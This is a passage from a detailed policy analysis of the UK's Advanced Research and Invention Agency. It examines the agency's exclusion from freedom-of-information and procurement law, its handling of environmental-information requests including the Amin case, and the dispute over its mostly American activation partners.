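Vallance's main reason was almost the same as the Conservatives'. He said ARIA was "a small, agile body with limited administrative capacity", which is nearly the wording of the 2021 policy statement. Clement-Jones said the arguments were "sounding dangerously like" Callanan's. Vallance did not explain what had changed since Labour voted the other way, though Labour was now responsible for the agency.

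Vallance made a second argument that had little to do with workload. He said ARPA's originators believed other countries had failed to copy it because they "kept everything on too short a leash". That is a fair warning to ministers and finance officials, who can stop a project or demand early results, but a member of the public who asks for a document has neither power. The warning would apply to information requests only if scientists became more cautious because strangers might read their papers, as Philip Bond had argued in 2021 that they would. Vallance did not make that link or offer evidence for it.

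Lord Watts, a Labour peer, asked whether the government had considered how artificial intelligence might affect the FOI Act, since someone could use it to generate 100,000 questions in about half an hour. Nobody had discussed this in 2021. Vallance said he had not looked at it but accepted that it was possible, and treated it as another reason to exempt a very small organisation.

The worry is reasonable. Past counts come from a time when writing a request took some effort, which probably put off many people with only a passing interest. If that effort disappears, 47 requests a year could be a poor guide to the future. The FOI Act lets an authority refuse vexatious requests. An authority can also add together the cost of similar requests that one person, or several people acting together, send within 60 working days, and refuse them all if the total exceeds the limit. These rules would deal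 with most of Watts's 100,000 questions, but they would work less well against many separate people who each use AI to send one competent request on a different subject.

But automated requests are a problem for every public body, including a parish council whose clerk works alone. They are a reason to change the FOI Act, or to help small bodies comply with it, but no particular reason to exclude ARIA. The exclusion also doesn't protect ARIA from such requests. The ICO confirmed in a March 2025 decision that the EIR bind ARIA, so anyone can use AI to send it any number of questions about environmental information. The EIR let a body refuse manifestly unreasonable requests, but they have no fixed cost limit like the FOI Act's.

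### What 300 hours amounts to

The only measurement of ARIA's own workload in the debate came in reply to a broader question. Lord Grocott, another Labour peer, asked what freedom of information had cost the whole public sector. Vallance did not know, but said that ARIA had spent 300 hours "over the past few months" on requests under the EIR alone. He invited Grocott to imagine the scale of requests that might come through other routes.

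Three hundred hours is about 0.34% of ARIA's annual staff time, or about 40 days' work for one person. This assumes that ARIA had about 53 staff, each working 7.4 hours a day. After 25 days of leave and eight public holidays, a full-time employee works 227 days a year, or about 1,680 hours, which comes to roughly 89,000 hours for 53 people.

The annual figure is uncertain because Vallance gave the period only as a "few months". The 300 hours would imply a yearly total of 600 if they covered six months, or 1,200 if they covered three. The higher total would be 1.3% of staff time, or about 70% of one full-time job. ARIA has since grown, reaching 86 staff by March 2026, and 1,200 hours would be 0.8% of that larger workforce's time.

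At the FOI Act's official rate of £25 an hour, the 300 hours cost £7,500. Even the three-month assumption gives £30,000 a year, about 0.1% of the £30.7 million ARIA spent in 2024–25. The official rate is surely too low, since it dates from 2004 and ARIA hires expensive people. At £100 an hour, the yearly cost would be £120,000, or 0.4% of that year's spending.

If each request had reached the FOI Act's cost limit of 18 hours, the 300 hours would have covered between 16 and 17 requests. Most requests take less time than that, so the real number may well have been higher. Vallance did not say how many there were, so it is impossible to calculate ARIA's average time per request.

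A request can take longer than 18 hours, because that figure excludes time spent deciding on exemptions, consulting the companies concerned and blacking out passages. The last row of the table therefore doubles the time for each request.

| Assumption | Hours a year | Share of 53 people's time | Full-time posts | Cost at £25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hours covered a whole year | 300 | 0.3% | 0.2 | £7,500 |
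| 300 hours covered six months | 600 | 0.7% | 0.4 | £15,000 |
| 300 hours covered three months | 1,200 | 1.3% | 0.7 | £30,000 |
| 47 requests a year, 18 hours each | 846 | 1.0% | 0.5 | £21,150 |
| 47 requests a year, 36 hours each | 1,692 | 1.9% | 1.0 | £42,300 |

The bottom row is a deliberately pessimistic estimate in which every request is a big one. Even so, the work amounts to one full-time job, which matches mySociety's picture of one person processing requests in a corner. ARIA would have to receive about 250 requests a year, at 18 hours each, for them to take up 5% of the time of 53 people. That is more than five times the average number for DARPA or a research council.

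Vallance was right that the FOI Act would lead to requests on subjects the EIR do not cover, such as salaries, contracts, rejected applications and the AI programme. If EIR requests already take ARIA 300 hours in a few months, requests under the broader FOI Act would probably take more.

But the two totals cannot simply be added together. Some people now use the EIR because they have no other route, and they would ask many of the same questions under the FOI Act. The exclusion also creates some work, because ARIA has to answer only if the information is environmental, which gives it a reason to dispute whether it is. If the few months Vallance mentioned went back to the start of 2025, the 300 hours may include part of such a dispute. If both laws applied to ARIA, it would still have to decide which one covered each request, but the decision would matter much less.

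### Whose time it takes

Vallance's figure is a total of hours, so it does not show whose time was spent, or whether the work could be scheduled or interrupted something else. In a small agency, 40 days of an administrator's time is a minor expense, but taking 40 days from a programme director could delay decisions about millions of pounds.

There is a real risk that information requests would take up senior staff's time. When ARIA reviewed its refusal of one EIR request in 2024, it said that its chief executive would lead the review, which ran from August to October, according to Prospect. The review presumably took up only part of his time, but even a few days is a lot of a chief executive's time to spend on one request. ARIA could have chosen someone else, but good practice is for the reviewer to be someone who did not make the first decision, and an organisation of about 50 people has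 few senior candidates.

The FOI Act would also require some senior involvement. To use section 36, the exemption that protects frank advice, a body needs the reasonable opinion of a "qualified person". For most bodies this means a minister or someone a minister has authorised, usually the head of the organisation. ARIA would probably want to use section 36 for its most sensitive papers. An information officer could prepare each case, but the chief executive or a minister would have to decide it personally.

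Averages also don't show the rare request that leads to a long legal dispute. In August 2017 a Dr Kirkham asked the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of the councils that later joined UKRI, for information about a review of its doctoral training centres. Tribunals were still issuing judgments in the case in 2026. The Upper Tribunal's *UKRI v (1) ICO and (2) Kirkham* (2026) concerns whether a lower tribunal had applied the right legal tests for section 36 and for section 41, which covers information supplied in confidence. ARIA would probably rely on both exemptions.

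UKRI is large enough to handle a case like that. A similar case would distract ARIA more, and the fear of one might lead an agency to release papers it should have protected, or to spend heavily on lawyers at the start. This version of the burden argument is more convincing than the one ministers made, because it does not depend on a large number of requests. But UKRI brought that appeal itself. A public body has considerable control over how long it continues a dispute, and it has much less to dispute if it releases information early.

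## A test case under the environmental information rules

ARIA is excluded from the FOI Act but still bound by the EIR, so journalists have one way to demand documents from it. Lucas Amin and Peter Geoghegan of the newsletter Democracy for Sale used the EIR in 2024 to request information about research into climate measurement. ARIA took more than six months to hand over the last of the material, and the Information Commissioner found that it had broken the legal time limit. At least 31 more requests had followed by April 2026, nearly all about a different programme. ARIA's replies to them are the closest thing to a test of how the FOI Act would work if it applied to ARIA.

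### From request to ruling

The request concerned Scoping Our Planet, one of ARIA's research areas. In ARIA's outline of the area, Bale, Bohndiek and Chandra (2025) describe "serious measurement and modelling gaps" in what scientists know about the Earth system. ARIA had offered up to £500,000 each to small exploratory projects that might fill them. On 5 August 2024 Amin asked how many proposals ARIA had received, which organisations had won money, how much each would get, what its project was and what research outputs it had promised.

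On 29 August, within the 20 working days that the EIR allow, ARIA replied that this was not environmental information. Amin asked for an internal review the same day, objecting that ARIA had not made clear why. The chief executive led the review, and on 23 October ARIA repeated its position. But it also answered much of the request voluntarily. It said it had received 140 applications, gave links to summaries of the winning projects, and listed six awards with their values.

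ARIA had still not sent the promised research outputs, so Amin complained to the Information Commissioner on 29 November with help from the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025). The Commissioner told ARIA during the investigation that he considered the information environmental. On 18 February 2025, 137 working days after the request, ARIA sent Amin the outputs of 11 projects, with passages removed from two of them. It sent the values of the other five awards on 27 February, explaining that in October it had not yet signed those agreements or had only just signed them.

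The formal decision came on 17 March. According to the summary in the ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2025), the Commissioner upheld the complaint about delay but not the one about the removed passages. Mishcon de Reya wrote that the decision established "for the first time" that the EIR cover ARIA. That is true, but ARIA had never disputed it, and the disagreement was over what information counts as environmental.

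### How indirect an effect can be

Regulation 2(1) of the EIR defines environmental information under six headings. They are:

- the state of the air, water, soil, landscape and living things, including genetically modified organisms
- factors that affect these, such as energy, noise and emissions
- measures, such as policies and programmes, that affect or are likely to affect any of the above
- reports on how environmental law is working
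- economic analyses used in such measures
- human health and safety, so far as the state of the environment affects them

Amin's case depended on the heading for measures and the words "likely to affect". The ICO sets a fairly low threshold for that wording. The chance of an effect must be "real and significant" and substantially more than remote, but the effect need not be more probable than not.

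Even so, the Commissioner needed several steps to reach that conclusion, because an instrument that detects methane does not change the amount of methane in the air. He reasoned that ARIA's money would pay for research, the research would improve climate monitoring, and better monitoring would lead people to change their behaviour and do less damage to the climate. He accepted that this link was indirect but did not think it implausible. He also quoted a passage from ARIA's website about an £81 million programme to build an early-warning system for the climate. The passage seems to describe a different programme in the same field, not the awards of about £5 million that Amin had asked about, so it adds little.

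David Allen Green, a former government information lawyer who wrote about the case in Prospect, found ARIA's position "ludicrous". He suggested that public bodies often respond to an unwelcome request by denying that the law applies at all, and that ARIA had done so without considering how this would look. He also blamed a habit in central government of treating publicly funded projects as private. In his view, ARIA should have accepted from the start that the EIR applied and relied on the exceptions, as it eventually did.

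ARIA should have done what Green says. It would then have released the same material months earlier and avoided the embarrassment. But the legal point was less absurd than he makes it sound, given how many steps the Commissioner needed to decide it. Other public bodies have readily accepted that their papers are environmental information, as the Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC, 2014) did for a climate-engineering project. That project, however, was about injecting particles into the stratosphere, which has a much more obvious link to the environment than a new sensor does.

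Green also thought that whoever left ARIA off the FOI Act's list had forgotten about the EIR, since Parliament could have excluded ARIA from those regulations too after Brexit. That would have been harder than he suggests, because Britain is still a party to the Aarhus Convention, the 1998 treaty behind the regulations, which obliges its members to give the public access to environmental information.

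### The passages ARIA kept back

ARIA relied on two exceptions for the passages it removed. One of them, regulation 12(5)(e), protects confidential commercial or industrial information if four conditions are met. The information must be commercial or industrial, the law must protect its confidentiality, that protection must serve a legitimate economic interest, and disclosure must damage the confidentiality. To meet the third condition, the public body must show that disclosure would more likely than not harm the economic interest.

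ARIA pointed to binding confidentiality clauses in its funding agreements. It also gave the Commissioner statements from the two recipients, the University of St Andrews and Cranfield University, about the harm they expected. The Commissioner read the passages and agreed that disclosure would reveal technical details of both projects to competitors and could damage one recipient's relationship with a partner.

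The other exception, regulation 12(5)(f), protects the interests of people who supplied information voluntarily and have not agreed to its release, if the public body has no separate right to disclose it. The Commissioner did not rule on this exception because the first was enough.

The Commissioner still had to apply a public-interest test, which under the EIR starts from a presumption in favour of disclosure. He weighed the size of the awards, £499,256 for St Andrews and £356,834 for Cranfield, against the value of keeping commercial confidences, fair competition between researchers, and the amount ARIA had already released. ARIA had also argued that researchers need a "safe space" at an early stage, which is close to the argument Philip Bond made in 2021. The Commissioner did not mention this argument in his own reasons, so the decision neither supports nor undermines it.

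The ruling supports the critics who said in 2021 that ARIA could protect sensitive research without a total exclusion. The FOI Act would probably protect such research better than the EIR did, because its exemption for commercial interests also covers harm that is merely likely.

### What came out, and whether it hurt anyone

Much of what Amin received was already public. On its *Scoping Our Planet* web page, ARIA had given the number of applications and said that it chose the winners within three weeks of the deadline. It had published the remaining award values in January 2025. The new information was the milestones, which were the tasks and dates that each recipient had agreed to.

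The milestones, which ARIA later published on its website, are mostly mundane. An Oxford team had to produce 100,000 synthetic images of clouds by October 2025 and have a network of cameras working by June 2026. Cranfield had to sign a collaboration agreement with Cambridge and Microsoft. Asterisk Laboratories, which received £499,921 to study clouds in satellite images, had to begin by incorporating a company, setting up its payroll and finding an office. Two of the deadlines were given as 31 June and 31 November, although both months have only 30 days.

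A hostile newspaper could have run a critical story about the company with no office, which is the kind of coverage John Womersley had worried about. But an outsider would need milestones to check whether ARIA's projects deliver what they promised. It is also reasonable to question the award values, since nine of the 11 were within £6,000 of the £500,000 maximum, which suggests that applicants set their budgets by the limit.

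The disclosure about the St Andrews project was close to useless. ARIA removed the dates and nearly all of the detail, leaving headings such as "Scalability Report". The public can read a summary of the project but cannot tell what the university must deliver, or when.

Neither ARIA nor any of the recipients appears to have reported harm from the release. This is only modest evidence that it was harmless, because ARIA removed the passages most likely to cause damage, and a company may never find out that a rival has learned from its plans. The known burden was staff time, including the chief executive's. Nobody seems to have uncovered any wrongdoing.

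### The government's version

Lord Clement-Jones asked about the case in the House of Lords on 8 July 2025. Westminster Brief records that Lord Vallance, the science minister, said ARIA "fully complies with its responsibilities" under the EIR. Less than four months earlier, the Commissioner had found that ARIA had breached those responsibilities over the projects named in the question. Vallance did not mention the breach, though he may have meant that ARIA was complying by then, which its later record supports.

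He also said that ARIA publishes its responses to all EIR requests. But on its *Reporting and policies* page, ARIA promises only a log of responses that include material "likely to be of wider public interest".

ARIA has explained the exclusion to people who asked about it. In December 2025 it gave one of them the same reason as ministers had, the burden on a small team, and said it was committed to "building in public" by publishing its plans before inviting applications and naming the projects it funds. ARIA did not have to answer, because the question was not about the environment.

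### Thirty-two replies

The log lists 20 requests made to ARIA between August 2024 and January 2026. ARIA's website also has later replies, numbered up to 32, the last dated April 2026. The table covers the 20 requests in the log.

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| About climate cooling or geoengineering | 18 |
| About anything else (Amin's, and one on ARIA's duty to protect biodiversity) | 2 |
| Answered within 20 working days | 15 |
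| Answered in 30 to 40 working days | 3 |
| Answered late (Amin's) | 1 |
| Dates unclear | 1 |
| Too burdensome as worded, according to ARIA | 1 |

The median reply took 19 working days, excluding Amin's request and the one with unclear dates. The EIR allow up to 40 days for complex requests, so all 18 of these replies were on time, counting one from the date the requester clarified it. But ARIA tends to use the time it has, sending ten of the 18 between the 18th and the 20th day and one on the 40th.

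The requests skew towards geoengineering because of ARIA's programme on cooling the climate. Four requests about geoengineering arrived between 25 and 28 April 2025, shortly before ARIA announced which projects it would fund. In at least seven of the 20 requests, the writer assumed that somebody was already spraying or seeding clouds over Britain. One person asked which materials ARIA had used over Leigh, near Manchester, and another asked which Scottish airports the "cooling flights" used. In March 2026, ARIA was still explaining that it had carried out no outdoor experiments in the UK.

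George Freeman had predicted "often spurious" requests, and these fit his description. They are also easy to answer. ARIA usually replies with a short letter and extracts from its website, and it answered a question about cloud-seeding chemicals in two working days. Some were hardly requests, and a public body gets letters like these whether or not a law obliges it to answer. One demanded proof that ARIA had not sprayed aerosols. ARIA treated it as an EIR request in April 2026 and replied within three weeks.

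Other requests produced documents that ARIA would probably not have volunteered. One was about how ARIA had chosen the independent committee that oversees the cooling experiments. In response, ARIA released slides marked "Not for public distribution". According to the slides, the committee's working procedures would go to ARIA's chief executive for approval, which is useful to anyone judging the committee's independence.

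In January 2026 somebody asked ARIA for about 16 months of correspondence about outdoor experiments. ARIA objected to the size of the request and replied on 6 February that it would refuse unless the requester narrowed it by 6 March. ARIA said that its searches had produced 74,764 results, which would take 3,115 hours to check at two and a half minutes each. That total is inflated, because ARIA added up 13 overlapping searches, so a document could count several times, and some of the searches, such as "legal" with "assessment", did not name the programme. Counting only the searches that mentioned the programme or outdoor experiments, and leaving out obvious duplicates, gives about 9,000 results and 374 hours. That is still a lot of work for one request, so the objection looks justified despite the inflated figure. The same person had received 1,020 pages from ARIA less than three weeks earlier.

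The ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026) records another dispute, a complaint to the regulator from someone who wanted more information about the cooling programme. The Commissioner rejected it in May 2026 because ARIA probably held nothing further. Like Amin, though, the complainant had got more by asking again. ARIA at first supplied only a link to its website, then produced the project proposals after the complainant asked for a review.

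### What this predicts about the FOI Act

The record suggests that ARIA would get more requests than the critics assumed in 2021. Thirty-one of the 32 requests arrived in the 11 months to the end of March 2026, or about 33 a year. DARPA and the British research councils averaged 47 or 48 a year, but those requests could be on any subject, while nearly all of ARIA's are about one programme.

The work per request may also be greater than the critics thought. The log lists only seven or eight requests by the time Vallance gave the Lords his figure of 300 hours, which implies about 40 hours each. The true average is lower if the log is incomplete, and these early requests included Amin's long dispute and several very broad ones. On the pessimistic assumption that the FOI Act tripled the number of requests to 100 a year and each took 40 hours, ARIA would need between two and three full-time staff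 for them, out of a workforce of 86. The cost would be noticeable but manageable for an agency that spends over £150 million a year.

The FOI Act would make the largest requests easier to refuse. ARIA had to argue that the request for correspondence was "manifestly unreasonable" and then weigh the public interest. Under the FOI Act it could have relied on the 18-hour limit alone.

The log is a poor guide to the requests ARIA would receive under the FOI Act. Most people who used the EIR were worried about the weather or their health, whereas more FOI requests would probably come from journalists, rejected applicants and competitors. Those requests would be harder to answer with a link, and they would test the exemption for frank advice, which the EIR cases did not. The log also does not show whether programme directors have become more cautious. ARIA's climate scientists have worked under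 the EIR from the beginning, while most of their colleagues have had little to fear from the regulations. Comparing the two groups might be informative, but nobody seems to have done so.

### The programmes out of reach

The EIR apply to information, not to whole programmes, so a person could use them to ask any part of ARIA about its energy use. The table gives the probable position for most of each programme's work. Only the work on climate cooling and Scoping Our Planet has come before the Commissioner.

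| ARIA's work | Do the EIR reach it? |
|---|---|
| Climate cooling, climate tipping points, Scoping Our Planet | Yes |
| Helping wild species and ecosystems adapt | Yes, as information about biodiversity |
| Programmable plants | Probably, since the definition names genetically modified organisms |
| Aircraft that stay in the stratosphere for communications | Arguable |
| Cheaper computing for AI | Mostly not, apart from matters such as energy use |
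| Safeguarded AI | Mostly not |
| Brain technology, mitochondrial DNA, resistance to viruses | Mostly not, since health counts only where the environment affects it |
| Robotics and machines that can smell | Mostly not |

The Commissioner's generous reading of "likely to affect" could stretch these limits. ARIA's slides for the oversight committee described its AI safety work as a way to model and control "everything from the electricity grid to our immune systems". If a project within Safeguarded AI were meant to run an electricity grid more efficiently, a requester could argue that it was likely to affect energy use and emissions. That link would be at least as direct as the one the Commissioner accepted for climate sensors. The argument would not apply to a project on pure mathematics, or to a request about why ARIA chose one AI laboratory over another.

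## The exclusion from procurement rules and the dispute over where the money goes

Under procurement law, losing bidders can often learn who won, at what price and why, which a rejected AI laboratory could not learn through the EIR. Public bodies have to provide this information even if nobody asks for it. ARIA does not, because Parliament exempted it from procurement law as well as freedom-of-information law. Critics had largely stopped contesting the procurement exemption by December 2021, but the argument over who gets ARIA's money resumed in September 2026, when a former science minister asked why most of the organisations it pays to help commercialise research were American.

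### What other public buyers have to do

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, governs public purchases above certain values, roughly £140,000 for a central government body buying services. Section 11 bars a covered body from making such a purchase except as the Act allows, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins explains. In an ordinary competition the buyer has to:

- advertise the contract on a central website
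- state in advance how it will choose the winner
- send each bidder whose tender it assessed a summary of that assessment and, as the Welsh Government (2024) sets out in its guidance, of its assessment of the winning bid
- publish an award notice and wait at least eight working days before signing
- publish the details of the signed contract, and the contract itself if it is worth more than £5 million

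A losing bidder that sues during the waiting period automatically stops the buyer from signing the contract until a court decides otherwise. A bidder that sues later may win damages. The buyer can skip the competition only on certain grounds, and must publish the ground it relies on. These notices can be detailed even for small purchases. One on the government's procurement website, Find a Tender (2025), for a £45,000 research database contract, gave the supplier's name, the date of the decision and the reason for not holding a competition, which was that only one supplier had the necessary rights.

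Procurement rules apply to purchases, in which the buyer pays for something it receives, but not to grants, which support work the recipient wants to do. Section 2 of the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets ARIA make both, since it may "commission or support others". In research the two are hard to tell apart. ARIA's funding looks like a purchase because ARIA sets milestones and can stop paying, but more like a grant because ARIA doesn't keep the rights to the results.

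The 2023 Act exempts many contracts for research and development services that are meant to benefit the public, as did the regulations it replaced. A good deal of ARIA's research funding would therefore fall outside procurement law even if ARIA were an ordinary public body. The exclusion matters more for spending that supports the research, such as on equipment, consultants, the firms that help run programmes and, arguably, the activation partners.

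### How the exclusion grew slightly

Schedule 3 to the ARIA Act excluded the agency from the Public Contracts Regulations 2015 by amending their definition of contracting authorities. The definition ended with an exception for the Queen in her private capacity, and the Act added "or the Advanced Research and Invention Agency" to that exception. The change took effect on 25 January 2023, the day ARIA was established.

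The Procurement Act 2023 then replaced the regulations. Section 2 lists ARIA as an "excluded authority" alongside MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and the Act widened the exclusion in two ways. The ARIA Act had amended only the rules for ordinary public contracts, but the 2023 Act combined these with the rules for utilities and concessions, as the innovation centre Connected Places Catapult notes. The 2023 Act also excludes organisations that count as publicly controlled because ARIA controls them.

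Neither change has had much practical effect so far. ARIA does not run a utility or license companies to operate public services, and the rule on controlled organisations would matter only if ARIA set some up or took them over. The new Act did not narrow ARIA's exclusion, but it gave ordinary buyers more freedom to design their own competitions, which probably reduced the gap between them and ARIA.

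In 2021 ministers offered a substitute check, saying that ARIA's framework document would require an independent internal auditor to report on its procurement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and ARIA agreed to follow the document, *ARIA Framework Agreement Feb 2023* (2023), but it states that it "does not convey any legal powers or responsibilities". A company that thought ARIA had treated it unfairly would struggle to rely on the document in court.

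It is also hard to tell how well this check works. Forvis Mazars, the accounting firm that carries out ARIA's internal audits, issued four reports in 2025–26, on the diversity of job applicants, data governance, programme monitoring and partnerships. ARIA lists no report on procurement in its accounts for that year, though the firm may have audited procurement in another year. The partnerships report gave the highest rating and asked for one low-priority improvement. It may have examined how ARIA selects partners, but ARIA publishes only the auditors' ratings, not their findings.

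### Favouritism, speed and contracts that change

The Bill reached Parliament when looser rules on public contracts were hard to defend. Early in the pandemic, the government had bought protective equipment without competition and used a "high-priority lane" for suppliers whom ministers, MPs and officials recommended. The National Audit Office reported in November 2020 that about one in ten suppliers in the lane won contracts, compared with fewer than one in 100 of the others. Opposition MPs argued that excluding ARIA from procurement rules would invite the same favouritism.

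The comparison is imperfect because procurement law did apply to those purchases, and its emergency provisions allowed the government to skip competition. But the law also gave the courts a standard to apply. In January 2022 the High Court ruled that the priority lane had broken the duty to treat suppliers equally, although it thought the suppliers in the case would very likely have won their contracts anyway. That duty came from the 2015 regulations, and Parliament was about to exempt ARIA from them.

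Someone who suspected ARIA of favouritism would instead have to show under general public law that it had acted irrationally, unfairly or beyond its powers. Courts are often reluctant to review a public body's commercial decisions on those grounds. ARIA's complaints procedure ends with the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who by law cannot investigate most contractual and commercial matters. A rejected grant applicant might have a better chance of success than a company that lost a contract.

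Conflicts of interest are a particular risk at ARIA because it hires specialists to choose among people in their own fields. Its chair resigned in 2026 after critics accused him of a conflict of interest. ARIA has a conflicts policy and publishes a register of interests for board members, committee members and programme directors. However, its policies page said that these people disclose their personal shareholdings to the agency, which does not publish them. If a programme director funds a start-up, an outsider would first want to check whether the director owns shares in it.

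Ordinary buyers do not have to publish their staff's shareholdings either. The 2023 Act requires them to assess conflicts for each purchase and to confirm publicly that they have done so, but not to release the assessment. The exclusion therefore removes a legal duty here but deprives the public of little information. No one appears to have shown that ARIA has awarded a contract through favouritism.

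Ministers said they wanted the exclusion mainly so that ARIA could buy as quickly as a private company, work with suppliers unused to government tenders, and change its contracts as the research changed.

The evidence on speed is mixed. ARIA advertised for its first activation partners on 3 May 2024 and announced them on 9 October, just over five months later. A public buyer bound by procurement law could have met every legal deadline in that time. But ARIA can also move much faster. Its list of planned purchases for the summer of 2026 includes a £5 million contract for a partner in its Scaling Inference Lab, a testbed for AI hardware (ARIA, 2026). ARIA planned to choose the partner by "market assessment", which presumably means approaching suitable suppliers without an open competition, and apparently expected to begin the search and start the contract in the same month. For an £8.3 million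 neurotechnology contract on the same list, it planned a competition lasting about three months.

The argument about unusual suppliers has weakened. Ordinary buyers can now design simpler competitions. ARIA also received almost 200 applications when it advertised publicly for activation partners, so advertising did not put off the non-profits, investors and start-ups it wanted.

The need to change contracts is the most convincing of the three reasons. An ordinary buyer can usually end a contract, but extending it by more than 10% or materially changing what it covers requires a specific legal ground or a new competition. The buyer can build changes into the contract if it describes them unambiguously. A funder that expects many of its projects to fail and a few to grow quickly can't do that, because it doesn't know what the changes will be. ARIA's research agreements let it stop future payments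 at 60 days' notice, and ARIA warned in its 2024 advertisement that it might add money, work or time to any contract.

This justifies letting ARIA amend contracts freely, but not withholding who won them or how much they grew. Parliament could have relaxed the rules on amendments and kept the duty to publish. ARIA also doesn't always need that freedom. When it redirected its programme on climate tipping points in 2026, it planned a second competition, worth £13.45 million.

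### Following the first call for partners

The first call for activation partners shows what the exclusion changes in practice. ARIA (2024) published a contract notice on Find a Tender, although it had no legal duty to. It wanted organisations that would "unlock latent ideas, empower talent, support new ventures" over 36 months, and left them to propose how. Applicants could send a two-page outline by 29 May (the notice gives the year as 2004) and had until 19 July to submit a full proposal.

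The notice gave a fair amount of detail about the process but less about the money. It referred to a "total funding value" without giving the figure. ARIA put the award criteria in separate documents, which ordinary buyers may also do. ARIA wrote "Not Applicable, see the ARIA Act 2022" in the box for the body that hears challenges.

Shah (2026), an ARIA product manager, later described three selection tests in *One year of Activation Partners*. Applicants needed a strong record of turning research into practical results, together with technical depth and an appetite for speculative work. They had to show a clear commitment to their plans and to working in the UK. Their proposals also had to be new or tailored to ARIA, with evidence that they were unlikely to happen without its support. Nine organisations passed, fewer than one in 20 applicants. ARIA had published the call before the 2023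 Act took effect, so the table compares it with what an ordinary central government buyer would have had to do under the 2015 regulations, assuming those regulations covered the contracts.

| | ARIA's 2024 call | An ordinary buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Published voluntarily | Required |
| Criteria | In separate documents; ARIA described its three tests in 2026 | Required in advance, normally with weightings |
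| Number of applicants | "Almost 200" | Number of bids, in the award notice |
| Winners | Nine, announced on ARIA's website | Required in an award notice within 30 days |
| Value | A combined yearly total in the accounts | Required for each contract, unless publication would harm commercial interests |
| Explanation for losing bidders | No duty under procurement law | Reasons, scores and the advantages of the winning bid |
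| Text of the contract | Standard terms, with blanks for the details | Redacted contract, under government policy |
| Later changes | No duty to publish a notice | Notice required for some changes |
| Legal challenge | General public law only | Claim under the regulations, normally within 30 days |

The gap is widest after the award. ARIA's announcement (2024) described what each partner would do. Pillar VC, for example, would run fellowships placing AI researchers in British laboratories, and Renaissance Philanthropy would build communities of scientists. ARIA's accounts do not show how much each partner received, though the agency also publishes quarterly data on contracts and payments. ARIA's *Terms and Conditions for the Supply of Services* is public, but it is a template with blanks for the supplier's name and address. By comparison, UKRI, which funds research and must follow procurement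 law, has published batches of redacted contracts since 2022.

An ordinary body might also have avoided many of these duties. ARIA said it would fund the partners through contracts and grants, and procurement law does not apply to grants. At least one partner seems to have received a grant, since an executive at Convergent Research thanked ARIA for "iterating on grant terms". An ordinary body could also have argued that the contracts were exempt because they were for research services, although that argument would be weak for networking events and start-up training. The table therefore shows the most duties that the exclusion could have removed.

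### Why so many American partners?

Five of the nine founding partners are American: Pillar VC, Fifty Years, Convergent Research, Renaissance Philanthropy and Venture Café. Nucleate UK is the British branch of an American non-profit. Amodo Design and Cambridge University Health Partners are British. Google DeepMind is also British, but an American company owns it, and ARIA does not pay it.

ARIA spent £3.3 million on the other eight partners in 2024–25 and £17.7 million in 2025–26, an average of about £2.6 million each over the two years. The 2025–26 amount was 14% of ARIA's research and development spending. The department committed a further £5 million to double the number of fellows on Pillar's programme. If the extra fellows cost about as much as the original ones, ARIA's own funding for the fellowships was probably also about £5 million.

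On 8 September 2026 Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, appeared before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked her why most of the partners were based in the US when ARIA is supposed to benefit the British economy. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), he argued that Britain can attract investment in discoveries but struggles to commercialise them. He feared that the partners would become "acquisition partners", helping foreign investors to profit from the best of ARIA's intellectual property, and asked whether ARIA should prefer British partners.

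Fisher replied that ARIA had chosen "world-class deep tech investors" and required them to "establish UK operations and to invest all the money in the UK". She thought whether a company "doesn't die" mattered more than where its investment came from. She did not see foreign acquisition as "a huge risk", and said that keeping science companies in Britain was a job for the whole "ecosystem", not only ARIA.

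Her condition answers the complaint that British public money is going abroad. In its accounts two months earlier, ARIA had also said that its funding does not go into the partners' own investment funds or cover a foreign partner's costs of incorporating in Britain. But Drayson mainly worried about what happens when a company that began on one of these programmes later raises more money or sells itself, and a rule about where the partner spends ARIA's grant does not control that.

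Pillar, a Boston venture capital firm, shows why he might worry. Schwartz (2025) reported that it was about to start investing from a new $175 million fund in March 2025. Through the fellowships, it gets to know promising researchers in British laboratories before most other investors do, which has commercial value even if ARIA puts nothing into the fund. This could also benefit the researchers, who might otherwise find no investor, and that was essentially Fisher's argument.

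Drayson was slightly wrong about ARIA's intellectual property. ARIA told the trade body techUK that it does not keep intellectual property rights or take shares in the companies it supports. But this strengthens his point. As a shareholder, ARIA could at least profit from a foreign takeover, and with enough shares it might be able to block one. Without shares, it depends on whatever conditions it has written into its agreements.

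The available figures do not settle the dispute. ARIA (2025) said in December 2025 that more than 82% of its research funding supports UK-based teams. According to its 2025–26 accounts, ARIA awarded 14.6% of funding outside the UK, or about £32 million of the £221 million in new agreements. An American partner with a British office may well count as British in both figures.

The early results are promising but cannot show who will benefit in the end. Fifty Years supported 86 scientists and engineers in its first 15 months in Britain, and they started 26 companies that raised more than £7.5 million. ARIA has not said how much of that came from American investors, or how many of the companies would have existed anyway. It will take years to learn where the successful companies settle.

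If procurement law had applied to ARIA, award notices could have shown the committee what each American partner cost, and losing British applicants would have learned how ARIA had compared them with the winners. That would have helped Drayson, but Britain and the United States both belong to an international agreement that bars public buyers from discriminating against each other's suppliers in the purchases it covers, which exclude some services. Where the agreement applies, an ordinary public buyer could not have given British partners the preference he wanted. ARIA marked the call as outside the agreement in its 2024 notice, so it was probably free to prefer British partners, but it chose an open international competition.

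ARIA has kept that approach for a much larger second round. In February 2026 it proposed to spend £100 million on eight to ten new partners, nearly five times what the first group had cost in two years (ARIA, 2026). It announced five on 22 September, two weeks after the hearing. According to ARIA's *Activation Partners* page, the contracts were still under negotiation. Newlab and Open Athena are American, Adaptyv Bio is Swiss, the BioInnovation Institute is Danish, and only the Edinburgh Genome Foundry is British.

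## What ARIA publishes and what the National Audit Office checks

ARIA publishes its larger payments every quarter, so Lord Drayson could have found part of what it pays its activation partners on its website. Ministers of both parties have cited such publication to defend ARIA's exclusion from the FOI Act. In July 2025 Lord Vallance told peers that ARIA "publishes all its information on recipients of programme funding", along with its operating payments and the regional spread of its money, as Westminster Brief records. He also cited the NAO's yearly audit. ARIA publishes a great deal, but "all its information" is an exaggeration, and the audit is not meant to show whether ARIA spends its money well.

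### What anyone can look up

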